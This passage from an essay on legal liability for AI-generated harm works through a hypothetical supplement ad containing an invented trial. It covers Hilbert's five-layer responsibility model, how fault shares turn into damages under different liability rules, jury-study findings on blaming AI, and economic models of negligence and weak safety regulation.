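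The easiest way to prevent the harm in the supplement case was for the company to read its own ad. But a company with $50,000 in the bank has no more to lose from a $3 million judgment than from a $50,000 one, so liability gives it too little reason to be careful. The principle then has to extend to the party that could have taken the next easiest precaution, which was probably the agency.

### Hilbert's five layers

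Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, has tried to combine fault, control and foreseeability in one method. His Perspective article in the journal PNAS, *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), starts from the fact that machine learning needs a goal that people choose. People also choose the training data, the setting and the prompt, so Hilbert treats an AI's output as the combined result of many people's intentions and divides the work into five layers.

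| Layer | What people decide | Who decided it in the supplement case |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective function | What the training rewards | Model developer |
| 1. Training and alignment | The data, the design and the feedback that shape the model's behaviour | Model developer |
| 2. Deployment | Hidden instructions, safeguards and audience | App builder; the network for its headline tool |
| 3. User interaction | The prompt | Agency |
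| 4. Duty of care | Whether to watch for harm after release and correct it | Agency, app builder and network |

For each party, a court would ask whether its choice was intentional conduct, whether that choice caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of the responsibility follows. A party's share grows with how specifically it intended the output. Hilbert compares a model to a die. The maker of a one-faced die knows how it will land, while the maker of a fair six-sided die has chosen only the odds. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides, so its developer is responsible for the odds, including the odds of known kinds of harm, but did not pick each sentence.

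This method gives clear answers in some cases. As under California's AB 316, no company can escape responsibility by arguing that the model acted by itself. A customer that strips out a model's safeguards takes on responsibility that would otherwise be the developer's. In the supplement case, if the app's hidden instructions told the model to "include a persuasive proof point", the builder's share should be larger than the developer's, because that instruction came much closer to asking for an invented trial than anything the developer did.

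If the instructions said only to write a persuasive ad, the method would be much less decisive. The builder and the developer would both have intended persuasive text in general, and Hilbert gives no formula for turning degrees of intention into percentages. The layers describe how an output is made, so they don't fit the supplement company well. It never used an AI system, but it was the only party that knew there had been no trial. If the company approved the ad, Hilbert could count that under the duty of care.

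A deeper problem is that the developer's intention will nearly always be the least specific of any party's, even when the developer could prevent the harm most cheaply by improving a model that thousands of apps use. Hilbert partly addresses this by holding developers responsible for failure rates they knew or should have known about.

Hilbert accepts that shares are hard to prove when one company supplies data, another trains the model, a third adapts it and a fourth deploys it, and suggests borrowing from Superfund, the 1980 American law on cleaning up polluted land. In Hilbert's summary, each contributor is liable for its share unless it shows otherwise. The actual rule is harsher, because a polluter is normally liable for the whole clean-up unless it proves a reasonable basis for dividing the harm.

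*Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), which Hilbert cites, is an example of that proof. Two railway companies had owned part of the land under a chemical business in California. The trial judge estimated their share of the liability by multiplying three fractions: their 19% of the land, the 45% of the business's life during which it used their land, and the two-thirds of the pollution that came from chemicals spilled there. This gave about 6%, which the judge raised to 9% to allow for error. The Supreme Court accepted the 9% share.

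A false sentence has no obvious unit of measurement, unlike land, years or chemicals. Even so, moving the burden of proof to the companies would help the supplement buyer. The builder would have to produce its hidden instructions and the developer its test results, or risk paying more than their share. Companies would also have a reason to keep the records they now delete after 30 days.

Hilbert's other models do not require dividing the loss among the parties. In the United States, an excise tax on each vaccine dose pays for a compensation fund. About 60% of the fund's awards come through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for AI could pay the stroke victim quickly. But if every developer paid the same levy per request, none would save money by having a safer model than its rivals.

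Hilbert discloses having testified as an expert in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI. The article's claim that American courts are converging on company responsibility also calls for caution, because it relies mainly on four cases, including the early ruling in *Garcia*.

### From shares of fault to money

After a court has assigned each party a percentage of the fault, other rules determine what the victim receives. Suppose the loss in the supplement case is $100,000, and the court assigns 50% of the fault to the supplement company, which is bankrupt, 15% to the agency, 10% to the app builder, 20% to the network and 5% to the model developer.

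| Party | Share of fault | Each pays only its own share | The others cover the missing half | The network is made to pay everything, then recovers the others' own shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement company (bankrupt) | 50% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Agency | 15% | $15,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| App builder | 10% | $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Network | 20% | $20,000 | $40,000 | $70,000 |
| Model developer | 5% | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
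| **Victim receives** | | **$50,000** | **$100,000** | **$100,000** |

Under several liability, each company pays only its own share, so the victim absorbs the bankrupt company's half. Under reallocation, the solvent companies divide that half in proportion to their fault. The agency has 15 of their combined 50 points of fault, or 30%, so it pays 30% of the missing $50,000 on top of its own $15,000. In this example, each solvent company's payment doubles.

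A California appeals court did the same calculation in *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), described in Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*. The solvent defendants were 10% and 40% at fault. The court divided the insolvent party's 50% between them in proportion to their fault rather than equally, so their shares became 20% and 80%.

Under joint and several liability, the victim would probably collect the full $100,000 from the network or the developer, because both can pay. If the network paid, it could then claim a total of $30,000 from the agency, the builder and the developer, and would bear the other $70,000 unless the court also reallocated the bankrupt company's half. If the developer paid, it would recover $45,000 and bear $55,000, although it was only 5% at fault.

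Arizona abolished joint and several liability in most cases from 1988 because solvent defendants who were barely at fault had been paying the shares of insolvent ones. Myers argues in *Tort "Reform" in Arizona* that the replacement was comparably unjust because the injured person now bears those shares instead. Both results seem unfair, but the second seems harder to defend when the victim did nothing wrong, because every defendant held liable is at least partly at fault.

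Many American states use compromises, and these can fail badly when fault is spread among many companies. In Texas a defendant is generally liable for the whole loss only if it bears more than half the fault. None of the four solvent companies comes close, so the victim would get $50,000. In Oregon, according to Justia's *2021 Oregon Revised Statutes* (2021), defendants in injury cases pay only their own shares, although a court can reallocate shares that can't be collected. But it can't reallocate them to a party with 25% of the fault or less, according to the text published by FindLaw. That exemption is meant to protect minor contributors, but here it would cover all four solvent companies, and the victim would again get $50,000.

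The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law from 1977, handles this better. It keeps joint and several liability but, as Brewer explains, softens the rule by reallocating uncollectible amounts among all the parties at fault. The Act's text, quoted by the Michigan Supreme Court (1994), includes the injured person among those parties.

Suppose a jury assigned 10% of the fault to the stroke victim for stopping the medicine and reduced the companies' shares proportionally. The bankrupt company's share would be $45,000. The victim would bear $8,182 of that plus their own $10,000, and receive $81,818. If each company paid only its own share, the victim would receive $45,000.

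Finding the victim at fault can matter far more than that. In Tennessee, a victim who is 49% at fault recovers 51% of the loss, but one who is 50% at fault recovers nothing. Under Maryland's older rule, any fault by the victim generally bars a negligence claim. The network's lawyers would therefore have good reason to focus mainly on the victim's decision to stop the pills.

### How do people divide the blame?

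In an American trial, the jury normally sets each party's percentage of fault. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people might divide fault when an AI system is involved. They briefly trained 199 Americans in legal fault and had each judge two of four invented cases. The cases involved scammers who used a cloned voice in a fake kidnapping, a man who was harmed after following an AI-written weight-loss plan, an AI tool that leaked an author's manuscript, and an AI system that deleted a business's data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that ran the AI, the AI's user and the AI system. They then divided it again without the AI system, because it is not a legal person and can't pay.

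About 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one case. When they had to reassign that blame, much of it went to parties other than the company. In the manuscript case, three people began with the same division: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One of them gave all of the AI's 15% to the company. Another ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user. On a $100,000 loss, this last division would reduce the victim's maximum recovery from $90,000 to $75,000.

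How common this is depends on the benchmark. If the company should take on all of the AI's blame, as an employer does for an employee, some of the blame was misplaced in 71 of 97 judgments (73%). If people should instead scale up everyone else's share in proportion, as courts usually do when a defendant is insolvent, some was misplaced in 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is better evidence of a bias against victims and users, because the higher one also counts people who only kept the remaining shares in proportion.

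The weight-loss case is the closest to the supplement ad, and its result is unfavorable to the stroke victim. Participants put an average of 64% of the fault on the man who followed the plan, enough to bar him from any compensation in Tennessee. However, the plan, unlike the supplement headline, had advised him to see a doctor.

In the last stage, Nguyen and colleagues showed participants how their percentages would translate into money, to test whether people would distort their judgments to get a victim paid. Few did. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed a legal threshold after participants learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that never learned of one. One participant raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which it became liable for the entire loss, and justified the change with an assumption that wasn't in the case.

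Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators should apply joint and several liability to companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. That would protect a victim when the blame moves to a user who can't pay. They acknowledge that it would not help when the blame moves to the victim alone, as it did in 24% of the judgments that blamed the AI. The study's participants all had university degrees, worked alone and heard no lawyers, whereas real jurors discuss the case with each other.

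The experiment doesn't separate the model's developer from the company that deploys it. Nguyen and colleagues reason that both are likely corporations that can settle their shares by contract. That works for Microsoft and OpenAI, but a three-person app builder usually has to accept the developer's indemnity clause as written.

Some research does distinguish the developer. In one study in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), participants judged an AI system that helped decide which patients should get priority for medical care. Those whose explanations never mentioned the developer or the user blamed the AI significantly more, while those who did mention them blamed the developer more. People seem to blame the machine partly because they aren't thinking about who built it. If so, a lawyer may change the result by naming the developer and describing its choices.

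Nguyen and colleagues also cite a survey in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. None of this research covers a chain with an agency, an app builder, a network and a developer, so nobody knows how a jury would divide fault among them.

### Do fixed shares make companies careful?

A division of the loss that looks fair after an accident can still do a poor job of preventing the next one. Suppose an app builder and a network could each check health ads for fabricated evidence. The numbers below are hypothetical and could be in thousands of dollars a month.

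| Who checks | Expected harm | Cost of checking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| App builder only | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Network only | 50 | 8 | 58 |
| Both | 25 | 13 | 38 |

Society does best if both check. But suppose the builder always pays 10% of the harm and the network 20%, however careful they are. The network spends 8 on its check, because that cuts the harm from 100 to 50 and the network's payment from 20 to 10. The builder could then spend 5 to cut the harm from 50 to 25. But its own payment would fall only from 5 to 2.5, so it doesn't check, and the total cost stays at 58.

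The problem gets worse as the chain gets longer, because the shares can't add up to more than 100%. If the network is already checking, the builder would need a share above 20% for its own check to pay for itself. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a more general model and also finds that companies verify their AI's work too little when they bear only a fraction of the damage the AI does.

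Liability for carelessness fixes this by making what a company owes depend on what it did. Under a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. If a check costs 5 and prevents 25 in expected harm, a builder that skips it is liable, while a builder that runs it owes nothing.

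Suppose the network checks and the builder doesn't. If liability is joint and several and the builder is the only careless company that can pay, it faces the whole expected harm of 50, so spending 5 on a check is clearly worthwhile. If it owed only its own share, a jury would still have to divide the careful network's 20% among the careless parties. The builder's share would rise from 10% to 12.5%, or 6.25 of the expected 50, which is more than the 5 the check costs. Checking now removes all of the builder's liability, whereas under fixed shares it removed only half.

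The repair works only if a court can determine which checks were reasonable and whether the company made them, which is hard if the company has lost its records. The repair also gives a careful company no reason to produce fewer risky ads, a weakness of negligence that Shavell pointed out. If the network and the builder both check, the remaining harm of 25 falls on the supplement company or, if that company is bankrupt, on the victims.

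### Weak rules that apply only downstream

Regulators can also set a minimum level of safety instead of waiting for lawsuits. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model of what happens when that minimum applies only to the company that adapts an AI model for a particular use, such as an app builder.

The simplest version has one developer and one builder. The developer first brings the technology to a safety level β₀, and the builder then raises it to β₁. Safety is a single number, and the cost of adding it grows with the square of the amount added. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies agree in advance how to split that revenue. Either can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. If the developer's share of the revenue is δ and the other quantities are set to 1, the profits are:

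Developer: δβ₁ − β₀²

Builder: (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

The table applies these formulas with an equal split of revenue.

| Rule | Safety added by the developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Minimum of 0.4 for the builder only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the builder | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

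Without a rule, the final product is safer than the minimum of 0.4 requires, but imposing the minimum lowers its safety by a fifth. The builder must now reach 0.4 by itself or leave the market, and it still makes a small profit if it stays. The developer therefore stops investing in safety, because it saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.05 in revenue from the less safe product. The builder loses most of its profit.

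If the two companies split the revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. A lower minimum changes nothing, while one somewhat above 0.5 makes the product safer. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum will backfire in this simple game however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets some of it.

Rules for both companies can leave everyone better off, as the last row shows. Each company would like to invest more if it could be sure that the other would too, but neither can rely on the other's promise unless rules make it binding.

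The model's biggest simplification is that customers notice safety and pay for it. People who buy an ad-writing app may not care much whether it invents trials, since the harm falls on someone else. The model also assumes perfect enforcement. It still gives reason for concern about negligence law, because a standard of care that courts enforced only against app builders would work much like a minimum safety standard for the builder alone. The American rule that protects component suppliers moves the law some way in that direction.

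*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that weak minimum safety rules don't backfire in a different model, in which several downstream firms compete with each other and bargain with one developer over fees. The firms bear the costs of accidents, so each adds safety until it reaches the level it wants. If the developer does less, the firms do more, so a weak minimum doesn't change the final level of safety. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the app builder adds the same amount whatever the developer does, unless a rule forces it to add more. Whether a weak rule backfires may therefore depend on whether app builders already make up for a model's faults. An agency whose account manager approves drafts without reading them closely may not be doing so.

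Tsoy also concludes that the developer may invest too little in safety training, because it recovers through its fees only part of the benefit to all the firms that use its model. Fines on downstream firms help somewhat, since firms that fear accidents will pay more for a safer model. In an extension of Tsoy's economic model, making the developer liable produces similar results.

Like Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, and the main analysis doesn't count harm to consumers directly. Both models still support setting some safety requirement for the developer, though Tsoy adds that a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market.
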